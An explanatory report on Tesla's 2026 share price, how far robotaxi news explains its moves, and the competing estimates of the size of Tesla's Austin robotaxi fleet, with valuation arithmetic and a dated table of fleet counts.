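# Tesla's Share Price and Its Austin Robotaxi Fleet in 2026

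## What is a robotaxi, and why does Tesla's share price depend on it?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and drives itself. Passengers order one through an app, and the company that runs the service keeps the fare without paying a driver. The two main American robotaxi companies are Waymo and Tesla. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and began selling rides in 2018. Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs, opened its own service, called Robotaxi, in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. Tesla still makes most of its money by selling cars, but its share price is far higher than its current car profits justify. Investors cite robotaxis as a large part of the reason.

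### Who is driving

People use "self-driving" for several arrangements, which differ in who has to watch the road. The engineering society SAE (2022) grades cars from Level 0 to Level 5, and the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but these are driver support features, and the person in the driver's seat is still driving when they are on, even with both feet off the pedals. A Level 2 driver has to be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*, a guide from the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. From Level 3 up, the car does the driving, though at Level 3 a person may still have to take over when the car prompts them. Level 4 cars never require this but work only in certain places or conditions, while Level 5 cars have no such limits. SAE's example of Level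 4 is a local driverless taxi, which may not have a steering wheel.

The version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that Tesla sells to car owners is Level 2 driving software, despite its name. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, it can change lanes, make turns, follow a route on almost any road and park at the destination. The owner must pay attention throughout and remains responsible for the car's speed and control. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, including owners who paid for the software outright. A subscription does not make an owner's car a robotaxi, although the Austin robotaxis run an adapted version of the same software.

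A car with a safety monitor falls between driver assistance and a car with nobody in charge of it. The car drives itself, but an employee rides along who can stop it or take over. According to Wccftech, when Tesla's service opened, the monitor sat in the front passenger seat, within easy reach of "emergency stop" and "pull over" commands on the car's screen. A smooth ride of this kind is weak evidence that the car could manage alone, because the monitor may need to step in on only one trip in a thousand.

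A driverless car here means one with no employee inside to supervise it, though people may still monitor it remotely. Tesla calls this "unsupervised" and Waymo calls it "rider-only". Tesla monitored its first Austin cars both remotely and from the passenger seat. Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned in City AM's *Musk's robotaxi launch* that Tesla would need "an army of remote operators" unless FSD had improved a great deal. A monitor in every car costs roughly as much as a taxi driver, so the business investors have in mind begins only when the cars run without onboard monitors, and it stays a good business only if each remote operator can look after many cars.

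Tesla uses the name Robotaxi more loosely than any of these definitions allow. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the shareholder report for the spring quarter, listed seven metropolitan areas where Robotaxi was running. Six of them, in Texas and Florida, had unsupervised cars. In the seventh, the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety driver was using FSD (Supervised), the Level 2 software. By SAE's test, a human is driving the Bay Area cars, so they are not robotaxis, despite Tesla's brand name.

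### Austin, June 2025

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin with 10 or 12 vehicles, according to Condon (2025) in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*. All were Model Ys, the sport-utility vehicle that Tesla sells to the public, and they ran in a limited area of the city from six in the morning until midnight. Bloomberg News' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* reported that Tesla hand-picked a friendly group of small investors and social media influencers as riders. They live-streamed their trips, so the earliest public impressions of the service came mostly from people inclined to like it.

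If each of twelve cars had made 20 trips a day at $4.20 a trip, the service would have taken in about $1,000 a day, or about $368,000 a year. The 20 trips are a guess, and probably a generous one. Tesla's shares were then worth about a trillion dollars in total.

Analysts disagreed about how fast it could grow from there. Seth Goldstein of the investment research firm Morningstar told Condon that the service would be a success when anyone in Austin could download the app and use it, which he did not expect before 2028. He seems to have been too pessimistic about Austin. Tesla announced in June 2026 that unsupervised cars were operating across the whole metropolitan area, although Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported that customers sometimes waited more than half an hour for one.

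On 3 September 2026 Tesla added a second vehicle, the Cybercab, to the Austin service. It has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla intends it to be the fleet's main vehicle. The Cybercab makes Tesla more dependent on its self-driving software, because the car is useless if it can't drive itself, whereas Tesla can still sell a Model Y to someone who will drive it.

Waymo started years before Tesla, launching the first commercial robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2018, according to The Autopian. By June 2025 it had completed ten million paid rides with no monitor in the car, and had expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars use lasers and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's use only cameras. This is cheaper, and Musk argues that it will let Tesla expand much faster. He said on a call with investors that Tesla might end up with "99% market share or something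 ridiculous".

### What a share price measures

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report for the Chinese outlet Tencent News. That was some way below the record close of $489.88 on 16 December 2025. Tesla had about 3,237 million shares in the second quarter of 2026, so

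$386.47 × 3,237 million ≈ $1.25 trillion.

That figure leaves out shares that Tesla may have to issue later, for instance to employees with stock options. Including them gives 3,540 million shares and a market value of about $1.37 trillion, which is one reason published market values for the same day sometimes differ.

A price target is an analyst's estimate of where a share will trade, usually in twelve months' time. An analyst who set a target of $425 on the day of that close expected a rise of about 10%. Analysts can change a target because they have revised a forecast for 2035, even if nothing has changed in the robotaxi fleet now on the road.

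The forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the profit per share that people expect over the next year. If a share costs $20 and the company should earn $1 a share, the ratio is 20. For Tesla, take the quarter that ended in September 2026, when Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, reported an adjusted profit of $0.48 a share. Suppose that each of the next four quarters merely repeats it. The year's profit is then $1.92 a share, and

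$386.47 ÷ $1.92 ≈ 201.

A buyer on those terms pays $201 for each dollar of yearly adjusted profit, a figure that leaves out some real costs, chiefly the shares Tesla gives its employees as pay. Under standard accounting rules, the quarter's profit was only $0.22 a share, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about 439. Either ratio makes sense only to a buyer who expects profits to become many times larger.

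### Why a fare is worth more than a sale

Car sales are an unlikely source of that growth. They brought in $20.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 3% less than a year before, out of Tesla's total revenue of $28.05 billion. Net profit fell 43%, to $787 million. Musk wants to turn the company towards robots and robotaxis, but according to ntv's *Tesla bricht der Gewinn drastisch weg* (2026), Tesla has to make its money from selling electric cars for now. Revenue from robotaxi fares is so small that Tesla does not list it separately in its accounts.

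Robotaxis are attractive because Tesla can collect fares from a car for as long as it lasts, instead of selling it once. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla took in about $42,300 for each car it sold and spent about $35,700 making it, which left $6,600 for research, administration and everything else. For a rough comparison, suppose Tesla kept the car and ran it as a robotaxi for five years. If it made 20 trips a day at $10 each, 350 days a year, it would collect $70,000 in annual fares. If charging, cleaning, insurance, repairs and remote staff cost $50,000 a year, the car would clear $100,000 over the five years. After subtracting the cost of building it, Tesla would have about $64,000, nearly ten times what it would have made from the sale.

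Those robotaxi figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If running costs rose to $65,000 a year, the car would never earn back what it cost to build. Tesla also gives up a sale for each car it keeps, and its outlook mentions having to divide output between customers and "our owned and operated fleet". It has to pay for every car it keeps up front and wait years for the fares.

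Musk plans to get around this by using cars that people have already bought. Tesla has delivered more than ten million vehicles, and he has long promised that a software update will let owners send their cars out as robotaxis when they aren't using them, an arrangement he compares to Airbnb. Tesla could then take a share of the fares without building more cars. In October 2026 the company was still promising this for 2027. If it works, the fleet could grow about as fast as Tesla can update software, which is much of the reason the company's most optimistic investors are excited.

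Enthusiasm for Tesla's robotaxis predates the service. Fortune (2025) reported that Mesbahi, an enthusiast and former Tesla employee, live-streamed his search for a test car in the Austin heat shortly before the launch and gave up after half an hour. He said afterwards that robotaxis had been part of the case for owning Tesla shares "for a really, really long time".

Two days before the launch, Dan Ives, a Wedbush Securities analyst and one of Tesla's best-known admirers on Wall Street, predicted that Tesla's market value could reach $2 trillion by the end of 2026 (Confino, 2025, *Tech bull Dan Ives predicts Tesla’s robotaxi launch will catapult the company*). With the number of shares Tesla had at the time, that is about $620 a share, compared with $322 on the day he wrote. With ten weeks of 2026 left, the market value was still $1.25 trillion. Ives was valuing the whole company. A trillion-dollar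 market for robotaxis is a different and larger claim, because passengers would have to spend a trillion dollars on rides, presumably every year, and Tesla would get only its share of that.

Investors can reasonably pay now for a business that hardly exists, because a share is a claim on all of a company's future profits. They discount those profits for the wait and for the risk that they never arrive. Suppose a robotaxi business will be worth $1 trillion in five years. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year should value it today at $1 trillion ÷ 1.1⁵, or about $621 billion. If the investor thinks there is only a 50% chance of this, and that otherwise the business will be worth nothing, the value drops to about $310 billion. That is still a quarter of Tesla's market value in October 2026, and the calculation does not depend on how many robotaxis are on the road today.

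For the same reason, such a valuation is hard to prove wrong, and that made some professionals uneasy from the start. In the month of the launch, the investment firm Baird stopped recommending the shares because it found expectations of how quickly the service would grow "a bit too optimistic". Argus Research also downgraded Tesla that month, mainly because of Musk's public quarrel with President Trump, but it also worried that people were trading the stock for reasons that had little to do with the company's finances. Part of the premium also rests on Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing.

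The earnings from a dozen cars could not have justified a trillion-dollar valuation. The fleet could only serve as evidence about a much larger fleet to come. How can investors price a company on a service this small, and is it reasonable to do so?

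## When was Tesla's stock at its record, and what happened to it in 2026?

Tesla's stock had its highest close, $489.88, on 16 December 2025, days after Musk confirmed that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. In July 2026 Tesla reported record second-quarter deliveries and record capital spending, but its shares fell that month. They traded near $420 on 6 July and closed at $298.32 on 29 July, 39% below the peak and the lowest close in the months after it, according to Morningstar's *Tesla Up Nearly 13%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026), a summary of Dow Jones market data. On 7 December 2026 the stock closed at $368.12, about a quarter below the record.

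### The climb to the record

The previous record close was $479.86, on 17 December 2024. Between the two records, which were a year apart, the stock lost about half its value and then more than doubled. The low came in early April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs had shaken the whole market. According to a Bloomberg report carried by GDN Online (2026), Tesla's sales had also started the year badly, because the company was retooling its factories for a new Model Y and because many people objected to Musk's work for Trump.

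Musk then stepped back from government and returned to the robotaxi project. The Austin service opened in June, and its cars broke traffic laws on the first day, but this did not deter investors. In September the board proposed a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, which required him to deliver robotaxis, among other conditions. By the day of the record close, Tesla had added more than $915 billion of market value in just over eight months.

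Tesla's share price rose while the outlook for its car business got worse, which is good evidence that investors were buying the stock for some other reason. Americans had rushed to buy electric cars before a $7,500 tax credit expired at the end of September, and analysts expected Tesla's deliveries in the next quarter to be 11% lower than a year earlier. Their average forecast for 2026 deliveries had fallen to about 1.8 million cars, from more than 3 million two years earlier.

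It is weaker evidence that they were buying because of robotaxis in particular, because enthusiasm for AI was also lifting other companies, including Alphabet and the software company Oracle. Matt Britzman of the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown said in TTNews' *Tesla Share Price Nears Record High as AI Hopes Fuel Rally* (2025) that Tesla was trading "as much on sentiment" as on fundamentals. Irene Tunkel of BCA Research called it a bubble.

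### July 2026

Tesla ended 2025 at about $450 a share and had slipped to around $423 by the start of July 2026, despite an upgrade from JPMorgan in June. On 2 July it reported 480,126 deliveries for the second quarter, 18% more than the average forecast. The stock fell 7.1% that day. StockStory's *Tesla (TSLA) Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026) explained the fall as a case of "sell the news", in which traders who had pushed the shares up for four days by betting on a good number took their profits once it arrived. It also pointed out that Tesla's valuation rests on autonomy, which delivery counts don't measure.

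The strongest evidence that robotaxi news moves the price comes from the next trading day, 6 July. Tesla opened its service in Miami, reportedly the first city where it had started without safety monitors, and by the afternoon the shares were up 6.2% at $416.91. That rise of about $24 a share added about $79 billion to Tesla's market value, based on 3,237 million shares. No investor could expect that much from Miami fares, so the launch could be worth $79 billion only as a sign that Tesla could now open in one city after another without first paying for months of monitored driving.

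Even this gain can't be credited to the Miami launch alone, since StockStory also cited the strong deliveries. The gain also left the stock a little below its price before it fell on 2 July. By the close on 22 July, before that evening's quarterly results, the shares had fallen back to about $374, lower than before the Miami launch.

The results then caused the shares' largest fall of the month. Adjusted profit was $0.33 a share, while analysts had expected $0.54. Capital spending reached $5.79 billion, a quarterly record for Tesla, and free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was minus $1.09 billion. The shares were down about 13% the next morning. *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Price Down 14.5% on Disappointing Earnings* (Edgeman, 2026) gave a last trade of $319.69.

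The bad surprise was Tesla's low profit on revenue that came in about 7% above forecasts. Analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer blamed tariffs and pricing for the lower margins on cars and batteries, and saw signs that operating margins would stay lower. Tesla's record capital spending was below the $6.4 billion analysts had expected, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026). Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said this spending would keep growing for two or three years and that the company was arranging to borrow up to $30 billion to help pay for it.

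That week's Robotaxi news did not help the stock. Tesla had just launched the service in Tampa and Orlando. On the results call, Musk said that Robotaxi's mileage was growing by more than 10% a week, a rate that would multiply it about 140 times if it lasted a year. He also said Tesla had to be careful not to hurt anyone, and a Tampa driver had already filmed a Tesla robotaxi going the wrong way down a one-way street. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Stock Down, Tesla EV Market Share Up* (2026) said investors were indifferent to the growth figure because Musk has a record of promising too much. That may be part of the reason, but a profit 38% below forecasts is enough on its own to bring down most stocks.

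The earnings and the robotaxis are partly linked, because some of Tesla's rising spending went to Cybercab production and other AI projects. An investor who sold on 23 July could have still expected robotaxis to earn as much eventually, but expected Tesla to spend more to get there.

### From the low to November

The stock recovered in August. It closed at $365.44 on 11 September, 22% above the July low (Ryder, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Price Down 1.8%*). The Cybercab joined the Austin fleet on 3 September, perhaps the most important event for the robotaxi business that autumn, but Tesla's shares fell 3.57% over the month.

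The whole market fell on 5 November, just after Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, reported that investors were reassessing the AI boom and the future of data centres. The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost about 5%. Tesla lost $41.50, nearly 11%, and closed at $343.69, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Closes at $343.69 After Losing $41.50 on Thursday* (2026).

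A week later the stock was back at $397.45, but by 20 November it had fallen to $345.82, at the end of a very bad week for shares in general. On Monday 23 November it jumped 12.9% by mid-morning, to $390.52. If the gain held, it would be the stock's best day since 9 April 2025.

The main cause was Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive a few weeks after his departure. Scott (2026), in *EV Stocks Stage Historic Single-Day Rebound*, reported gains of 5% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies and 7% for the Nasdaq 100. Two smaller electric-car makers, Rivian and Lucid, rose 9% and 8%. Scott also credited the commercial launch of version 15 of FSD, which was good news only for Tesla.

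The launch may have added very little to the jump. On 5 November Tesla fell slightly more than twice as much as the Nasdaq, and on 23 November it rose slightly less than twice as much as the Nasdaq 100. Two days are too few to establish a pattern, but if Tesla normally moves about twice as much as the market when the market moves sharply, Huang's return was enough to explain the whole jump.

### The merger that did not happen

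For much of 2026 Tesla's price also reflected guesses about SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which first sold shares to the public in June. Many investors expected him to merge the two companies. That month the investment bank Jefferies warned that this expectation could turn Tesla into a "tracker" for SpaceX, a share that people buy mainly to own part of another company. Investors might buy Tesla to secure a stake in the merged company, and its price would then become "increasingly untethered from Tesla's own operating fundamentals", Jefferies wrote in a note quoted in Invezz's *Why Tesla stock is beating the broader market today*. Jefferies kept its neutral rating on the stock and assumed that robotaxis and humanoid robots would lose money at first.

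Musk encouraged the speculation in July by telling analysts that the companies had "more and more overlap". On a SpaceX earnings call on 20 October, he confirmed that both boards were considering a merger (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*). Tesla's shares were up about 4% the next day. That evening Tesla reported a poor third-quarter profit, yet by 27 October the stock had climbed from $386 to $407. A Wall Street estimate put the chance of a merger at 52% (Phillips, 2026, *Tesla Closed Up 4% at $407*).

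On 7 December the companies ended the talks because they could not agree on price and other terms. Tesla fell 10.36%, from about $411 to $368.12, while the Nasdaq lost 1.49%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Nvidia, Tesla sell-off deepens* (2026). If Tesla moves about twice as much as the Nasdaq, as the November days suggest, the wider market's decline would account for about 3 points of Tesla's fall. The other 7 points, roughly $30 a share, seem to be due to the end of the merger talks. That is more than Tesla gained on the day of the Miami launch.

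The fall also allows a rough estimate of how likely investors had thought the deal was. Before a merger, a share should trade somewhere between its value with the deal and its value without it:

share price = (chance of deal × value with deal) + (chance of no deal × value without deal).

Dan Ives, who had moved from Wedbush to Yorkville Ives, thought Tesla's holders would need more than $475 a share. If the deal would have paid $475 and Tesla on its own was worth about $380 on 4 December, an estimate that allows for the market's fall the following Monday, a price of $411 implies about a one-in-three chance of a merger. If investors expected only $430, the chance is above 60%. Ives's figure is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim in Tiarsmith (2026), in *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"*, that Wall Street was treating the merger as done.

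Jefferies was wrong that Tesla would follow SpaceX's price. *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Tesla rose 2% on a Monday in June when SpaceX fell about 8%, and that after Musk confirmed the talks, Tesla rose nearly 14% while SpaceX fell about 6%. Tesla was behaving more like a takeover target than a tracker. A target's shares usually rise when a buyer appears because the buyer has to offer a premium. Jefferies's warning about detachment holds up better. Tesla's shares fell by a tenth on 7 December, although nothing had changed in its factories or its Austin robotaxi fleet.

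Tesla's share price may still reflect some hope of a merger with SpaceX. Musk controls both companies, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* that the announcement could be part of a negotiation. A deal would still need approval from the holders of a majority of all Tesla shares, and Musk controls only about a fifth of them.

### Why published market values disagree

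Tesla's share price is a more reliable measure of this history than its market value, because publications use different share counts to calculate market value. Published figures put Tesla at about $1.63 trillion at the record close of $489.88, which implies 3,327 million shares. Berkowitz gave nearly $1.62 trillion for 4 December 2026, when a share cost about $411, which implies roughly 3,940 million shares. The two market values are almost equal, even though the share price had fallen 16%.

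The 3,237 million shares used above are Tesla's own basic count for the second quarter of 2026. The larger published counts probably include shares set aside for Musk under his pay awards. He can vote these shares before he earns them, but accountants exclude them from the basic count until he does. On 4 December the difference between the smallest and largest counts was worth nearly $300 billion.

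Tesla was worth about $1.59 trillion at the record, $966 billion on 29 July and $1.19 trillion on 7 December. These figures assume a constant 3.237 billion shares, although the actual number changed, so that they reflect only changes in the share price.

### How much robotaxi news explains

The table lists six of the days described above, with the news investors had at the time. Two of the price moves were measured partway through the day.

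| Day in 2026 | Tesla's shares | Robotaxi or FSD news | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | −7.1% | None cited | Deliveries well above forecast |
| 6 July | +6.2% (afternoon) | Miami opens without monitors | Good deliveries still recent |
| 23 July | −14.5% | Tampa and Orlando open that week | Profit far below forecast |
| 5 November | −10.8% | None cited | AI shares slump; Nasdaq down about 5% |
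| 23 November | +12.9% (morning) | FSD version 15 goes on sale | Huang returns to Nvidia; Nasdaq 100 up 7% |
| 7 December | −10.4% | None cited | SpaceX merger talks end |

Four of these six moves were larger than 10%, and robotaxi launches explain none of those four. The Miami launch is the only robotaxi event likely to have caused one of the six moves, and that move was the smallest. The list is incomplete. StockStory counted 14 moves of more than 5% in the year to early July, and robotaxi news may have driven some of the others. Still, knowing Tesla's launch dates in advance would have been little help in predicting its share price in the second half of 2026.

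Robotaxis could still account for a large part of the share price on each of those days. News moves the price when it changes what investors expect, and an investor who already expects hundreds of thousands of robotaxis in the 2030s learns little from the service opening in Orlando. That expectation can support the price for months without causing a sharp move on any one day.

It can also make Tesla more sensitive to news about other companies. Suppose a robotaxi business will be worth $1 trillion in ten years. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, that is worth about $386 billion today. If a market scare makes the investor demand 12%, the value drops to $322 billion, a loss of 16%, even though the forecast for robotaxis hasn't changed. A company that earned most of its profits in the next few years would lose much less. This is probably one reason Tesla moved about twice as far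 as the Nasdaq in November, though the same arithmetic applies to its plans for Optimus, and the two effects can't be separated using the share price.

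## How many robotaxis has Tesla had in Austin?

Tesla started its Austin service with about a dozen robotaxis in June 2025 and had several hundred there by the end of November 2026. Most of that growth came after the Cybercab entered service on 3 September 2026. For much of the time before that, reports put the fleet at about 30 cars. That was roughly right in December 2025, when an employee rode in every car. The same figure was reported in May 2026, but only for driverless cars.

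In September 2026, published counts of Tesla's robotaxis ranged from 8 to 476 because they used different definitions. The lowest count included only cars that people had recorded carrying passengers in Austin in a single week, while the highest included all the Teslas on a Texas state register.

### Where "about 30" came from

In August 2025 Tesla announced that it had increased its Austin fleet by 50%, but did not say how many cars it had started with. Electrek's *Tesla announces 50% increase in Austin Robotaxi, but 50% from what?* estimated about 20, so the new total would have been about 30.

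By 1 December, volunteers noting down licence plates had found 29 cars, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025). Ethan McKanna, a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University, had also worked out how to query Tesla's app and built a website, Robotaxi Tracker. Using his data, Electrek reported 32 cars that month and Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Is Only 34 Cars* (2025) reported 34. All the cars in the passenger service still had safety monitors. Electrek reported that Tesla usually ran fewer than ten cars at once, and Jalopnik put the number at around five.

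In late May 2026, Tesla had about 30 fully driverless cars in Austin and another 12 in Dallas and Houston, according to Quartz (2026), which used third-party tracking data taken from Yahoo. The data probably came from Robotaxi Tracker. *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reported that the site listed 39 driverless Teslas in Texas on 13 May, 27 of them in Austin. The other 12 match Quartz's count for Dallas and Houston, so "about 30" may be 27 rounded up. Quartz's figure may also come from subtracting those 12 from 42, the first official total for Texas.

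Either way, many of those cars were idle. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) reports that Robotaxi Tracker recorded only 14 driverless Teslas carrying passengers in Austin in the week to 26 May. The figure of 30 left out cars with monitors. Robotaxi Tracker's list for 13 May had 48 Austin cars open to riders, so 21 of them were not driverless.

The figure of 30 cars was out of date as a fleet size by July 2026. Tesla had 175 cars on the Texas register on 15 July, after adding 58 that day, according to Basenor's *Tesla Registers 58 More Model Ys for Texas Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a post on a Tesla accessory seller's blog. The register does not separate Austin from Dallas and Houston, but probably more than 30 of the 175 cars were in Austin, Tesla's oldest robotaxi market.

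About 30 may still have been a fair estimate of how many cars carried passengers in Austin in a typical week. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported that this number stayed between 20 and 40 for most of the year until September. However, the article used Robotaxi Tracker's data, and McKanna discovered in August that the site had been missing cars, so the true number for July was probably above 30.

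### How each count goes wrong

For the first 15 months, Tesla mostly announced percentages and multiples instead of the number of cars in its fleet. Late in 2025, Musk promised that the Austin fleet would "roughly double", again without saying how many cars it had. On the July 2026 earnings call, he said that Tesla was adding cars and cities "as fast as humanly possible", according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). When Tesla does give a number of "operating" cars, it can include cars that have only driven around the city on tests as well as those that carried passengers that day.

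The Texas register is the only official count. Until 28 May 2026, Texas required little of driverless cars beyond cameras, insurance and the ability to follow traffic laws, and companies did not have to disclose their fleet sizes. New rules then required companies to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles how many automated vehicles they operate. The first figures showed 42 Teslas statewide, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

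The register lists each car by its unique vehicle identification number. Companies certify that their own cars meet Level 4, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). The register usually lists more cars than are in service, because a registered car may be in a car park, under repair, or waiting for service to start in a city.

The register can also leave cars out. Volunteers had listed 48 Austin cars open to riders on 13 May, but two weeks later the register showed only 42 Teslas in all of Texas. Tesla probably registered only the cars it meant to run without monitors.

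Platform Aeronaut, a site that saves successive copies of the register, warns in its *Methodology* that the day a car first appears in its data is not necessarily the day the company deployed it. Tesla can register 200 cars in an afternoon and put them to work over the following month.

Robotaxi Tracker produces several numbers, which news reports often mix up. One is a running total of the cars that users have spotted. Users submit each car's licence plate with a photograph, and an administrator checks the submission before adding the car. Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* warns that the total may be far too low, because it includes only cars that someone has reported. It can also be too high, because a car stays on the list after Tesla stops using it. In spring 2026, Voronoi's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Fleet Is Nearly 100 Cars in One City* (2026) gave a figure of 97 for Austin, counting every car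 added since the launch. On 13 May the site listed 48 cars as open to riders and 56 as inactive, 104 in total, so a large share of Voronoi's 97 had probably stopped carrying riders.

The site's active count includes only cars that people have seen recently, usually in the past seven or 30 days. This excludes retired cars, but the count also depends on how many people record their rides. If half of them stop, the count will fall even if Tesla's fleet has not changed.

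A third number comes from waiting times. McKanna told Futurism that every five minutes his server checks Tesla's app for the passenger wait at about ten points in each service area. The site's software converts each wait into the distance a car could drive in that time. It then finds the smallest set of cars that could reach every point within the quoted waits, say nine, and the largest set of points that are too far apart for any two to share a car, say four. The published estimate is the geometric mean of the two results, here √(4 × 9) = 6. It roughly measures how many cars are working at that moment, ignoring any point where the app offers no car. Because it doesn't count the whole fleet, the estimate could be only about five in December 2025, when Tesla had 34 cars in Austin.

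### From monitors to empty front seats

The first public rides without a monitor took place in Austin on 22 January 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, announced them that day and said that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" among the monitored ones, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026). Tesla's safety report also starts its record of driverless miles on 22 January.

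Volunteers had been recording driverless cars in Austin for months by 6 June 2026, so that date, which some people also give for the start of driverless service, is too late. They may be confusing it with 3 June, when Tesla extended the service to the whole metropolitan area. Electrek (2026) counted about 20 driverless cars serving that area, which helps explain the long waits.

Tesla removed the monitors slowly. The number of driverless cars in Austin reached eight and then seemed to fall to four, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*. The article also suggested that a monitor might still be following some of them in a separate car. Wheel Front (2026) put the whole Austin fleet at 37 cars around then, so roughly one in nine was driverless.

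In August, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin no longer appeared to carry monitors. Robotaxi Tracker's users logged 170 rides there over two weeks, in 54 different cars, none with a monitor on board, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. A week earlier, the site had shown only 28 active driverless cars across six markets in Texas and Florida. Part of the increase came from McKanna revising the site's data sources. He had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team, which is a reason to want other evidence. Riders posting on Reddit and X did describe the same change.

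The August data allow a rough check on how many cars the volunteers were missing. Suppose Tesla had N cars in use and each logged ride was equally likely to be in any of them. The number of different cars that turn up in 170 rides should then be about

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)¹⁷⁰].

With N = 57, this gives 54, the number riders recorded. With N = 110, it gives about 87. So the fleet in use was probably closer to 60 cars than to 100, although some cars may have worked mainly where or when no volunteers were riding. Running totals were again higher. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* reports that someone spotted the 94th driverless plate in Austin on 18 August.

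### The Cybercab arrives

Tesla gave employees rides in the Cybercab at its Austin factory in July. By 1 September, the Texas register listed its first 45 Cybercabs and about 269 Model Ys, according to the Chinese car-industry report *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026) by 车圈内参. Two days later, the register listed 420 Teslas, still including 45 Cybercabs, according to Basenor's *Austin's Robotaxi Ramp-Up*. Tesla had apparently added about 100 Model Ys just before the launch.

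The Cybercab entered service in Austin on 3 September with an event for Tesla supporters and influencers, who posted many videos of their first rides on X. The number of Tesla robotaxis of both models that people saw carrying riders in Austin over a seven-day period rose past 100, but had dropped to 8 by 22 September.

Lambert took this to mean that the fleet had shrunk to about its size at the launch in June 2025, with "no net growth" in 15 months. The data don't support such a strong conclusion, because many of the people recording rides had come for the event and then gone home. Eight rides logged in a week can show at most eight cars, even if Tesla is running 100. Tesla may well have added cars for the launch and removed some afterwards, but a count of eight cars means little without knowing how many rides were logged.

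Lambert's wider figures are more useful. Of the 476 Teslas on the Texas register on 22 September, 409 were Model Ys and 67 were Cybercabs. Volunteers had matched 265 of these cars to licence plates and seen 179 of them in the past 30 days. Tesla had registered 285 of the 476 in the same 30 days, so many of the unseen cars may not have entered service.

On 10 October Tesla finally gave a figure, saying more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin. 金融界's *特斯拉得州Cybercab注册量达1107辆，感恩节单日注册285辆* (2026), an AI-written item on a Chinese financial site, described this as Tesla's most recent figure as of late November. The claim is consistent with the register, which rose from 67 Cybercabs on 22 September to 573 by the end of October. Tesla did not say how many of the 300 were carrying passengers or how many were on the road at once.

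### The counts in order

The latest counts date from 29 November 2026. Rows marked "Texas" cover the whole state, so they include cars in Dallas and Houston.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | 10 or 12 | Cars at launch, all with monitors | Fortune |
| August 2025 | About 30 | Estimate after Tesla announced a 50% increase | Electrek |
| 1 December 2025 | 29 | Cars on the volunteers' list, all with monitors | CleanTechnica |
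| December 2025 | 34 | Cars on Robotaxi Tracker, about five available at a time | Jalopnik |
| 22 January 2026 | "A few" | Driverless cars on the first day of such rides | Supercar Blondie |
| Spring 2026 | 37 | All cars, four of them driverless | Wheel Front |
| 13 May 2026 | 48 | Cars open to riders, 27 of them driverless | CleanTechnica |
| Week to 26 May 2026 | 14 | Driverless cars recorded carrying passengers | EVXL |
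| 28 May 2026 | 42 (Texas) | First official register | Insurance Journal |
| 3 June 2026 | About 20 | Driverless cars serving the whole metropolitan area | Electrek |
| 15 July 2026 | 175 (Texas) | Register | Basenor |
| Two weeks in August 2026 | 54 | Driverless cars in 170 logged rides | The Next Web |
| 3 September 2026 | 420 (Texas) | Register on the day the Cybercab entered service, including 45 Cybercabs | Basenor |
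| Early September 2026 | Over 100 | Cars seen carrying riders | Lambert |
| Week to 22 September 2026 | 8 | Cars seen carrying riders | Lambert |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 300 | Cybercabs operating, according to Tesla | 金融界 |
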